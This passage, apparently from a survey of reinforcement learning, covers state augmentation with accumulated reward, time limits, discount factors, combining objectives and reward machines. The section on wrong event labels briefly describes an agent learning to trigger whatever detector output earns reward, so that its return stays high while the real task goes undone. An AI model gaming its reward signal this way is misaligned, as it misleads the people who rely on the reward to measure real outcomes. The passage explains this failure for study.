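For the policy that returns 10 or −20, setting b = 10 and τ = 0.2 gives 10 − 5 × (0.1 × 30) = −5, as before. Once b is fixed, the policy affects only the expected shortfall below b, which is an expected utility. The agent can therefore start with a stock of −b and learn to minimise the shortfall, while an outer search finds the best b. During the episode, the stock shows how far the agent is from the threshold. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that an agent needs this information to keep later decisions consistent with an objective defined at the start. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same idea with the sign reversed, so the agent starts with a budget b and subtracts each reward from it.

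### What distributional dynamic programming can optimise

Ordinary dynamic programming stores an average return for each state. Distributional dynamic programming stores the whole probability distribution of the remaining return, here for each combination of state and stock. Each update computes the distribution of stock plus remaining return for each action, then selects the action whose distribution scores best on the objective.

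Pires and colleagues prove that this works in tasks of bounded length if the objective meets two conditions. First, if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying all returns by γ must never reverse a preference. For endless discounted tasks, their proof also requires that a small change in the returns changes the score by only a proportionately small amount. They do not know whether this third condition is necessary.

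| Objective | Tasks of bounded length | Endless discounted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average return | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | Yes | Yes |
| Highest CVaR, with a search over the initial stock | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | Yes | No guarantee |
| Highest probability of exceeding a target | Yes | Can fail |
| Certainty that the return is not negative | Yes | No guarantee |
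| Returns that match a given distribution | No | No |

Maximizing the probability of exceeding a target can fail in endless tasks because delay may appear harmless. Suppose an agent has a stock of 0 and a target of 0, and can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait. Waiting one step does not lower its chance of eventually exceeding the target, so the two actions tie. If the algorithm always breaks ties in favour of waiting, the agent never collects the reward.

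Matching a distribution fails for a different reason. Suppose the return should be 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A policy that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1 are equally far from this goal, but choosing between them with a fair coin achieves it exactly. Evaluating each policy separately cannot show that mixing them is better.

Adding the accumulated reward, or stock, to the state extends the range of objectives that dynamic programming can optimise much more than storing return distributions does. In undiscounted tasks of bounded length, both ordinary and distributional dynamic programming can optimise only linear and exponential utilities without the stock. Adding it lets ordinary dynamic programming optimise almost any expected utility u by using u(c + r) − u(c) as the reward, where c is the stock and r is the original reward. Distributional dynamic programming can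 then also optimise a few objectives that are not expected utilities, such as whether the return is certain to be non-negative. For infinite-horizon discounted tasks, Pires and colleagues know of no objective that only one of the two methods can optimise.

### Asking an agent for a particular score

Pires and colleagues built these ideas into a deep-learning agent called DηN, which receives an image of the environment and its current stock. In a 4×4 gridworld, the agent received a reward of 2 each time it entered or stayed in one corner, and −1 in another. The team set eight target discounted returns between −8 and 7 by changing only the trained agent's initial stock. Averaged over 30 training runs, its returns were all within about 0.15 of the target, such as 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8. A policy without the stock could not do this, because its input would be the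 same for every target.

In another gridworld, the agent could take a safe exit worth 1 or try for an exit worth 3, next to cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. Trained for CVaR, it took the safe exit when τ was small and the risky exit more often as τ increased. Its return was sometimes 0, which is poor at any level of risk. The team traced this to estimation errors that made all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Dividing by γ then made its negative stock more negative at every step, until no future reward could make up the shortfall.

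The team also tested DηN on Pong. Agents normally learn to win by as many points as possible, but this one had to produce a requested discounted score difference. Over 12 training runs, it averaged 1.90 for a target of 2, 0.88 for 1, −0.23 for 0, −1.03 for −1, −2.06 for −2 and −3.97 for −4. For a target of 4, it reached only 2.26, which the team attributes to a lack of useful training data for high scores.

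Two details of the Pong experiment limit what it shows about long tasks. Episodes lasted 25 seconds instead of the usual 30 minutes. At γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the discounted return by only 0.32, and one scored after a minute by 0.07, so later actions hardly affect the objective. The agent also needed practice with many different stocks. Because the stock does not affect how the ball moves, the team could recalculate recorded play as if the agent had started with a different stock, a technique they call stock editing. They could not reproduce their results without it.

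### Objectives that depend on more than the total

Some objectives depend on the individual rewards and not just their sum. A network engineer may care about the slowest link on a route, and an investor about the Sharpe ratio, which is the average gain divided by its standard deviation. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, convert such tasks into ordinary MDPs. If f is the objective, the agent's new reward at each step is the change in f:

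f(r₀, …, rₜ) − f(r₀, …, rₜ₋₁)

The state gains an extra variable h that holds enough information about past rewards to calculate this change. For the minimum, h is the lowest reward so far. For the Sharpe ratio, h consists of the mean reward, the mean squared reward and the number of steps.

In a two-step example, the objective is the lower of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The best policy gambles after a 1 and takes the 0 after a −1, for an average minimum of −0.15. An earlier method that omits h always takes the 0 and averages −0.5. Omitting h accounts for only 0.05 of this 0.35 difference, because always gambling also requires no memory and averages −0.2. The other 0.3 comes from the earlier method's update rule, which gives the wrong value for the gamble.

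The full list of rewards can always serve as h, but it grows with every step. A fixed-size h is possible exactly when f can be calculated from a fixed set of numbers that is updated one reward at a time. This condition can be difficult to check, so Nägele and colleagues give a simpler test that covers many useful cases. It applies if f can be calculated from the time step and k running quantities, each of which combines the rewards through an operation such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum. h then needs at most k + 1 numbers. The median has no fixed-size h, because any reward so far could still turn out to be the median.

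The benefits varied between experiments. In a simulated lunar landing, agents penalised for their highest speed achieved a better trade-off between speed and landing reward than agents penalised for squared speed at every step. This comparison changes both the reward and the state, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra input. On stock-market data, training on the exact Sharpe ratio produced a ratio of 13.33 in the training years, compared with 10.51 for a standard approximation. In later test years, the two ratios were 0.51 and 0.53 and did not differ significantly. The team attributes this to overfitting.

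### Several rewards at once

A task may have several rewards that the designer does not want to add together, such as pain relief and freedom from side effects. The return is then a list of totals, and a utility function turns the list into a single number. The designer must decide whether to average before or after applying that function, and this choice can change which policy is best. If there is only one reward, applying an increasing utility function to the average total does not change how that average ranks policies.

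*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example with two rewards, where the utility is the smaller of the two totals. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which of the two to receive next. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one, ends with (4, 4) and gets a utility of 4 every time. An agent that does not remember it picks the same one again half the time and averages 2.

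If the second agent tosses a coin, its average totals are (4, 4), so the utility of its expected total is 4, the same as for the agent with memory. But half of its episodes end with (8, 0) or (0, 8), which have a utility of 0. Vamplew and Foale recommend the utility of the expected total when the balance across many episodes matters, and the expected utility of the total when each episode matters. Each episode matters in medical treatment, for example, because a patient with severe side effects is not helped by another patient having none.

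### The costs of carrying the stock

Adding the stock enlarges the state space. If the stock can take 100 values, a table of 1,000 states becomes a table of 100,000. A neural network can generalise between similar stock values, but it still needs varied training data, as the Pong experiment showed. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) adds that, for CVaR, the enlarged problem gives a sparse learning signal, and that researchers often cap the rewards or use special training schedules to compensate. Adding the stock is unnecessary if it has the same value every time the agent reaches a given state, for example when all rewards come on the final step.

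Vamplew and Foale point out another drawback. An agent with a stock of accumulated reward still needs rewards after deployment to keep the stock up to date, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy does not. Updating the stock is easy in a video game or on *Jeopardy!*, where the scores are displayed. It is harder for a robot that learned to fold clothes or handle fluids in a laboratory where thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers measured its reward. If these sensors are missing or fail, the robot loses part of its state even if its own camera still works.

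Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions to update the stock. If rewards are random, the model predicts their average. In their two-reward example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, when the true reward is always (4, 0) or (0, 4). A policy trained on true rewards but given these predictions would average a utility of 2 instead of 4. They then add a route that always gives (3, 3). A policy trained with the reward model from the start would take this route and get a utility of 3. They therefore recommend training on predicted rewards if the true ones will not be available later.

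The same thing happens with the target of 3 points. Suppose a model replaces the true stock, 0 or 2, with its average of 1. An agent that really has 1 point should gamble, because the safe action would leave it at 2. A policy trained on true stocks but given this average would therefore gamble every time and reach the target 40% of the time. A policy trained without the stock would play safe and reach it 50% of the time.

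## Remaining time and the discount factor

The stock summarises the rewards an agent has already collected. The rewards the agent can still collect depend on the time left, which can also change the best action. Lepel and Barakat's proof therefore includes both the stock and the time step in the state.

A designer decides whether to give the agent the remaining time as an input and sets the discount factor, which determines how much a late reward counts relative to an early one.

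### When the best action depends on the clock

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) gives a minimal example called the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, where every further step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps, so the best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one, for a return of 1. With T = 10, jumping on the first step gives a return of 1 − 9 = −8.

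An agent that receives only the letter A or B cannot follow this plan, because A looks the same at every step. Its best deterministic policy is never to jump, which returns 0. Randomising helps only when T = 2, where jumping with probability ½ at each step returns ¼ on average. With three or more steps, no fixed probability of jumping gives an average return above 0.

In a time-limited task, the remaining time is part of the environment state because it determines when the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues describe such a task as a stack of T copies of the same environment, one for each time step, in which every action also moves the agent to the next copy. An agent that cannot observe the remaining time cannot tell the copies apart, which is a case of state aliasing. Episodes then seem to end at random, with a probability that depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, the starting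 state seems to end the episode with probability 1/T at each step if the agent stays there for the whole episode, but never seems to end it if the agent always leaves immediately.

In another of their examples, the Queue of Cars, the agent drives behind a slow queue and must reach an exit nine slots ahead before time runs out. Staying in the queue advances the car one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 probability of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

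Suppose a car is one slot from the exit. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queueing 50%. With two steps left, the car can queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%. The best action therefore depends on the time left, even when the car's position is the same. In the experiments, agents with a clock learned to adapt to both time and distance. Agents without one learned a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and the mixture varied with the random seed.

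### Leaked values

Leaving the remaining time out of the state can also harm training when the best policy doesn't depend on it. Pardo and colleagues show this in a gridworld with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move costs 1, staying put is free, and an episode lasts three steps from a random starting cell. The best policy is to move to the nearest goal if it is within three moves, and otherwise to stay put. Nothing random happens after the start, so the starting cell alone determines what to do.

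The team trained agents with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by bootstrapping, that is, by using the estimated value of the next state in place of the rewards that actually follow. Without a clock, the estimates for cells next to the two goals settled correctly at 49 and 19. For the other cells, a third of the updates came from a final step and the rest from earlier steps, so the estimates obeyed

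v(s) = ⅔ (−1 + γ · best neighbouring value) + ⅓ (−1)

At γ = 0.99, this gives about 31 for a cell two moves from the larger goal, 20 for a cell three moves away and 12 for a cell four moves away. The agent cannot reach the goal from that last cell in a three-step episode, so the cell's correct value is 0 if the other goal is also out of reach. Value has propagated from cells where the goal was attainable to cells where it was not. The resulting policy always headed for the nearest goal, incurring penalties for moves that could not get it there in time.

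The cell is a sufficient representation in this task, so Q-learning's error came from how it combined updates made at different times. Algorithms that learn from the complete return of each episode avoid this error, but they still can't solve the Last Moment problem without a clock.

### Nineteen control tasks and a dive

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect on 19 standard simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, all but one of which had a limit of 1,000 steps. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm, to train agents with and without the remaining time as an extra input, scaled between −1 and 1.

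At γ = 0.99, agents with and without a clock often improved together at first, and then those without one levelled off. As an agent learns to stay upright, more of its episodes reach the time limit, so similar-looking states produce increasingly different returns. At γ = 1, these differences are larger because late rewards keep their full weight, and training without a clock often collapsed.

The clock also changed the agent's behaviour in Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline. The agent without one never learned this, and at γ = 1 it sometimes stood still and collected the bonus for not falling.

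Many agents perform well without a clock. Pardo and colleagues suggest several explanations: the time limit may be too long to matter, the agent may rarely meet the same state at different times, or a small γ may hide the conflict. The observation may also contain a substitute for the clock, such as the distance covered. If the limit is fixed, elapsed time works as well as remaining time, and an agent with memory can count its own steps.

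### Tasks that end and tasks that training cuts short

The dive is correct if the objective is distance covered in 300 steps, but wrong if the robot is supposed to keep hopping, because the robot falls over on step 301. Engineers often impose time limits on ongoing tasks only to restart the agent in varied situations, and those limits are not part of the objective.

The two kinds of task need different updates. Most algorithms move their estimate of a state's value towards a target computed from the latest reward r and the next state s′. When the deadline is real and n steps remain before the action, the target is

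- r, if the episode ends for any reason, including the deadline
- r + γV(s′, n − 1), otherwise

When only training imposes the limit, the target is

- r, if the environment itself ended the episode, for example because the robot fell
- r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a timeout

Pardo and colleagues call the second rule partial-episode bootstrapping. At a timeout, it uses the estimated value of the last state in place of the rewards the agent would have collected afterward.

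The size of the errors is easy to calculate when an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, always sees the same observation and uses γ = 0.99, and training stops each episode after 300 steps.

| Treatment of the limit | Learned value |
|---|---|
| As an ending, with remaining time as an input | 95 at the start, falling to 1 on the last step |
| As an ending, without remaining time | About 75 throughout |
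| Bootstrapping at the limit, without remaining time | 100 throughout |

The falling values are right if the task ends at 300 steps, the constant 100 is right if it never ends, and 75 is wrong in both cases. With training episodes of 50 steps, the 75 would drop to 34, so shorter episodes make the agent undervalue the future more. Bootstrapping past a real deadline is the opposite mistake, because it counts rewards that the agent will never receive. On the last step, the agent estimates a future reward of 100 when only 1 remains, so it has no reason to dive.

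In the gridworld, bootstrapping at timeouts produced a policy that heads for the larger goal from every cell, which is best when time is unlimited. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of a few hundred steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a task where a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets, training episodes lasted 50 steps, which was usually enough time to reach at most one target. Agents that bootstrapped at timeouts still reached far more targets than standard agents in tests of 1,000 steps.

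The same correction explains a puzzling result about experience replay, in which an agent stores past transitions and trains on them again. An earlier study had found that a large store could badly slow learning in a gridworld. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they bootstrapped at timeouts, the size of the store made almost no difference. How often a state coincides with a timeout depends on the policy the agent is following at the time, so stored timeouts become misleading as the agent improves.

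### The discount factor as part of the objective

The weights in a discounted return add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Rewards lose weight gradually with distance, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. An outcome that appears only after 1,000 steps therefore has almost no effect on the return.

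Suppose the hospital robot can deliver one parcel to a nearby ward in 10 steps, or load a trolley and deliver five parcels to a distant ward in 200 steps. Either choice uses up its shift, and each parcel earns a reward of 1 on arrival. The designers want as many deliveries as possible.

| γ | One parcel after 10 steps | Five parcels after 200 steps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | One parcel |
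| 0.999 | 0.99 | 4.09 | Five parcels |

The choice with the higher discounted return changes at about γ = 0.9916. Below that value, delivering one parcel has the higher return, so even a robot with a perfect map, a clock and unlimited training delivers only one. The rewards count deliveries correctly, but the discount factor adds a preference for early deliveries that the designers never chose.

Discounting can also make an agent give too little weight to a later loss. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a branch that gives rewards of 0, 50, and −50 in that order. The rewards sum to zero, but their discounted value is 50γ(1 − γ), which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. An agent choosing between this branch and a modest alternative takes the branch at intermediate values of γ and the alternative when γ is very small or very large.

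### Reasons to discount anyway

If a task has no end, an undiscounted sum of rewards can be infinite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that bounded rewards and γ < 1 keep the return finite and make the Bellman update a contraction. Each update shrinks the largest difference between two value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge.

A shorter horizon also makes returns less noisy. If each reward has independent noise with variance 1, the discounted return of an endless task has variance 1/(1 − γ²). This is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, whereas an undiscounted sum over 10,000 steps has variance 10,000. An agent learning from noisier returns needs more data to tell which of two actions is better.

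Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a related benefit for agents that plan with an estimated model of their environment. They distinguish the evaluation discount, γₑ, which is part of the objective, from the planning discount, γ, which the engineer can choose freely. When the model is exact, the only possible benefit of setting γ below γₑ is less computation, but when the model is estimated from limited data, a lower γ can also improve the plan.

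They explain this as a form of overfitting. If the rewards are fixed and have no ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some transition rule, so planning can more easily select one that looks best only because of errors in the data. With 10 states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal in this sense when γ is close enough to 1.

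With n samples of each action in each state, and rewards between 0 and Rₘₐₓ, the loss in value is with high probability at most

Rₘₐₓ [1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)²] · √(L/2n)

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The first term is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it vanishes when γ = γₑ. The second grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as data accumulate. The best γ therefore usually lies somewhere in between and rises with n.

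In 1,000 randomly generated problems with γₑ = 0.99, Jiang and colleagues found that the best planning discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Short horizons suit these problems, however, because each action leads at random to one of five states out of ten, so the effects of a mistake soon fade. They also found that in a tree-search program for a harder problem, the best search depth likewise increased with the number of simulated trajectories. Newer systems that learn a model with a neural network have the same trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), planning 6 to 14 steps ahead worked best on all four tasks. At 20 steps, results on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the system's usual setting.

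A low planning discount therefore compensates for limited data, and an engineer should still judge the resulting policy by γₑ. A single discount factor may also suit some parts of a task poorly. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that just a few states can make a very high discount factor necessary, and suggests adapting the factor to each state.

### How OpenAI Five lengthened its horizon

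OpenAI Five was a system that learned to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, and beat the world champions in 2019. A match lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 of the agent's steps. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, converted the effective horizon into game time:

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, H would be only 13 seconds. If the agent acted four times as often with the same γ, H would be about 3 seconds, so γ determines H only once the designer sets the length of a step.

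OpenAI raised γ as its Dota 2 agent improved. In an early run, γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes (OpenAI, 2018). In the final system, H, the time in which a reward's weight falls to about 37%, grew from 60 to 840 seconds. In the first minute of a 45-minute match, the result has practically no weight at H = 60 and about 4% of its full weight at H = 840. The agent also received rewards for intermediate events, so it did not learn from the result alone.

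In a separate experiment, Berner and colleagues resumed training a skilled agent that had a horizon of 180 seconds. Longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, raised its win rate, with diminishing gains. The last extension may not have been essential, since a second agent, trained from scratch in the final version of the environment, had its horizon increased only from 180 to 360 seconds and still won over 98% of games against the system that had beaten the champions.

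### Step limits for language-model agents

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have mostly stopped discounting. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1, and *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this as typical when the only reward comes from checking the result at the end. These episodes are finite, so the return is finite even without discounting. With γ < 1, a correct answer would earn less the longer it took, which the survey regards as a possible but little-explored way to shorten responses. One exception is *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026), which gives less weight in training to words that follow a run of uncertain ones.

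Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, tested discounting on agents that carry out long tasks in simulated phone apps, such as rearranging a user's alarms. Their method rewards each turn for its progress, measured by the task's own acceptance checks. At all three model sizes, γ = 1 outperformed γ = 0.95. Discounting shortened the agents' attempts, and they failed more of the hard tasks. At γ = 0.95, success on turn 10 is worth 0.63 of its full value when seen from the first turn, and success on turn 40 only 0.14, although the user gets the same result. Ma and colleagues also blame γ = 0.95 for the poor results of GiGPO, a rival method that discounts by default. With the largest model, GiGPO completed 57% of the standard test tasks, while a simpler method that used only the final outcome completed 75%.

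Time still affects the objective when γ = 1, because these agents have a turn limit. In ProCredit, an attempt ends when the model declares the task complete or runs out of turns, and the outcome reward then depends on whether the task is finished. An attempt that needed one more turn therefore counts as a failure. This is right if users will impose the same limit. Otherwise, the limit is an artefact of training, and Pardo and colleagues' remedy would be to bootstrap at the timeout. Methods that only compare whole attempts have no value estimate to bootstrap from, so they train the agent to finish within the limit. An agent that sees its whole history can count its turns, but it also needs to be told the limit if the limit varies between tasks.

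### Combining objectives with different discount factors

Sometimes one agent serves several objectives that treat delay differently. For example, a household robot may work for two people, one more patient than the other. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding such objectives together can lead to the worst available outcome.

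In his example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the two discounted sums.

| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

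The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the plan it ranked last.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. He requires the combined preferences to obey the standard axioms of expected utility, to stay consistent over time, and to rank two options as equally good whenever they are equally good under every separate objective. If the combined preferences also depend only on the current state, and each objective has a nonzero influence, then the combined objective must discount at the same rate as every one of them, which is impossible when their rates differ.

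The solution is to let the weights of the objectives change with the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. It can then divide all the weights by a common factor without changing its choices. Storing the weights adds one number per objective to the state. If the common factor is 0.9, work still has a weight of 1 on the second day, and play has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Always working is still worth 3.00, but playing once more and then working is worth 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.98, so the agent now keeps to its plan and works.

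When the discount factors are constant, as here, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so a clock would serve the same purpose. Pitis's version also covers discount factors that vary with the state and action, for which a clock is not enough.

The drawback of consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the agent gradually forgets its earlier weights at a rate set by a number η between 0 and 1. He tries it on a variant in which the agent slowly comes to value occasional play. At η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the first day's preferences. At η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which gives up only 0.10 of that value. The proof does not determine η, so the designer must decide how far earlier preferences should bind later ones.

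## Rewards that depend on what has already happened

Some objectives depend on which events have happened, and in what order. Rewards for these objectives are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on the history as well as on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives two examples. A robot might earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and nobody has served it yet, or for serving food only if the diner has washed their hands and touched nothing dirty since.

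### Coffee on request

Suppose the state records where the robot is, whether it is carrying a cup, and whether somebody is currently asking for coffee. On Monday a nurse asks for coffee at nine, and the robot delivers it at ten past. On Tuesday nobody asks, but the robot delivers a cup at ten past anyway. The state and action at delivery are the same on both days, but the designers want a reward of 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. R(s, a) has a single value for that state and action, so it is wrong on at least one day.

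A robot that cannot remember orders also makes worse decisions. Suppose that there is an open order on 30% of its visits to the kitchen, regardless of what it did before. Making a cup that somebody ordered gives a reward of 1, and making any cup carries a penalty of 0.2. Without memory, the robot does best to make coffee every time, which gains 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per visit. If the penalty is 0.4, it does best never to make any. Gaon and Brafman describe both outcomes. A robot that uses one bit of memory to record whether an order is open gains 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 per visit with the smaller penalty and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 with the larger one.

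### Reward machines

The bit is a small example of a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them in response to events. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach rewards to the moves. Their simple reward machine consists of

- a finite set U of machine states, with a starting state u₀, and a set F of terminal states, which may be empty
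- a list of events that a detector can recognise, such as "request" and "delivery"
- a transition rule δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the set of events σ occurs in state u
- a reward rule δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that occur in each step. In the general version, each machine state supplies a reward function over s, a and s′ instead of a number, so an ordinary Markov reward is a machine with one state.

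The coffee task never ends, so it needs no terminal state. It needs two machine states, and two events can combine in four ways:

| Events in the step | From "no order" | From "open order" |
|---|---|---|
| None | No order, reward 0 | Open order, reward 0 |
| Request | Open order, reward 0 | Open order, reward 0 |
| Delivery | No order, reward 0 | No order, reward 1 |
| Both | Open order, reward 0 | Open order, reward 1 |

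The last row treats the request as coming just after the delivery, an order the designer has to choose. If the robot delivers a cup nobody ordered, two requests follow, and the robot then delivers two cups, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The second request did not change the machine's state, so only the first of the last two cups earns a reward.

If every order should count, the reward machine needs a separate state for each possible number of open orders, so four states can handle up to three orders. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that no reward machine can count without limit, because its set of states is finite. A stock is a number, so it can track any number of open orders.

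### The product of environment and machine

The agent now chooses its action from the pair (s, u). The pairs form an ordinary MDP, called the product, with the transition rule

p((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The environment moves as before, and the machine changes state according to the events. The reward now depends only on the current pair of environment and machine states and what happens next, so the Bellman equation applies again. Any policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task.

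The product has |S| × (|U| + |F|) states. With 1,000 environment states, the product for the coffee task has 2,000. If ten offices can each have an open order, the machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and the product has about a million.

The environment behaves the same way in every machine state, and the machine moves deterministically, so the agent can work out u and does not have to learn a million new sets of transition probabilities. An agent with access to the machine can also calculate what reward the same step would have brought if an order had been open, and learn from that. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such hypothetical steps counterfactual experiences. The stock editing in the Pong experiment worked on the same principle.

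The agent needs both the reward and the input u that the machine supplies. If an engineer uses the machine to compute the reward but does not give u to the policy, the reward is correct but the robot still gains only 0.1 per visit.

### From temporal logic to reward machines

The idea of enlarging the state automatically dates from the 1990s. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, trace it to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, who in 1996 had designers write rewards in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "previously" and "since". The coffee reward would be due whenever this formula is true:

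delivery AND previously (no delivery since request)

A program then translates the formula into an ordinary MDP whose states record the necessary history. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for reaching a goal the first time only. The environment has two states, one where the goal holds and one where it does not. The equivalent MDP has four, because it also records whether the goal held earlier, and only one of the four carries the reward. A designer who rewarded the goal state in the original environment would get an agent that stays there and collects the reward at every step.

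The 1996 method built the whole MDP and tried to make it as small as possible, which took a lot of computation. A year later, the same three researchers published a faster translation that adds variables freely and relies on the solver to ignore irrelevant ones. Thiébaux and colleagues build the enlarged states only as a search reaches them, because a planner with a deadline may never need the rest.

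All these planners start with a model of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues adapted the approach to agents that must learn how the environment behaves but can inspect the reward machine. They see little reason to hide the reward function from the agent, since someone had to program it.

### Learning the machine from experience

Gaon and Brafman consider an agent that doesn't know what earns the reward. It stores its histories and looks for an automaton that accepts exactly those that end in a reward. They try two established algorithms for finding this automaton.

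The first, L*, needs answers to two kinds of query. The agent checks whether a history earns the reward by trying to reproduce it, and checks whether a proposed automaton is correct by looking for a history that the automaton classifies wrongly. The second, EDSM, uses only stored histories. It arranges them in a tree and merges branches whose labels do not conflict. Merging lets the automaton generalise to new histories, but one wrong early merge can ruin the result.

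Gaon and Brafman prove that learning with L* converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. The proof assumes that rewards are deterministic, that a finite automaton can recognise the reward condition, that the underlying learning algorithm converges, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

In the simplest experiment, the agent chose among several levers and was rewarded after a sequence of pulls, such as four of lever 1 followed by one of lever 3. Ordinary Q-learning earned no reward, because with only one state its final policy always pulls the same lever. L* did much better than EDSM because the agent could reproduce any sequence at will.

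L* and EDSM each did better on a different task in a 5×5 grid where moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the agent had cleaned two stains, L* made little progress because the agent could rarely reproduce the specific histories it was asked for. EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million for an agent given the correct automaton. When the reward instead required two moves to the right just before picking, L* found the best policy and EDSM got stuck on a worse one. When there were several rewards to discover, the agent kept returning to one it had already found, which made the others harder to find.

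### Wrong event labels

Detectors make mistakes, and a reward machine carries each mistake forward. If the robot's microphone misses a request, the machine stays in "no order" until somebody asks again. If a task requires five events in order and the detector catches each one 95% of the time, the machine registers only 0.95⁵ = 77% of completed runs. A detector that falsely reports a broken ornament on 1% of steps will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step episodes, and if breakage ends the task, those episodes all fail.

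The effect of faulty labels depends on whether they also determine the reward. If the designers compute the reward correctly by other means and only the agent's copy of the machine receives faulty labels, "no order" covers some situations with an open order. This is state aliasing, and it lowers the return. The agent can then treat the machine's true state as hidden and estimate it. If the faulty labels also determine the reward, the agent learns to produce whatever detector output earns reward, and the return can be high while nurses wait for coffee.

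Faulty labels also make it harder to learn a reward machine. The detector may assign identical labels to two histories when only one earned a reward, and no deterministic automaton can fit both. Errors can also block correct state merges, which leaves the automaton with unnecessary states. Gaon and Brafman raise the related problem that random rewards are hard to distinguish from rewards that depend on history. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses faulty labels directly.

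### Automata written by language models

Designers can now use a language model to write a first draft of the automaton. *LANTERN* (Alinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates automata from plain descriptions of tasks, and mentions ARM-FM (Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) as an earlier system that used language models to write reward machines. In one task, the agent must collect a key and a shield, open a chest for a sword, and then defeat a dragon. The resulting automaton has five states in a row, linked by the events key, shield, sword and dragon.

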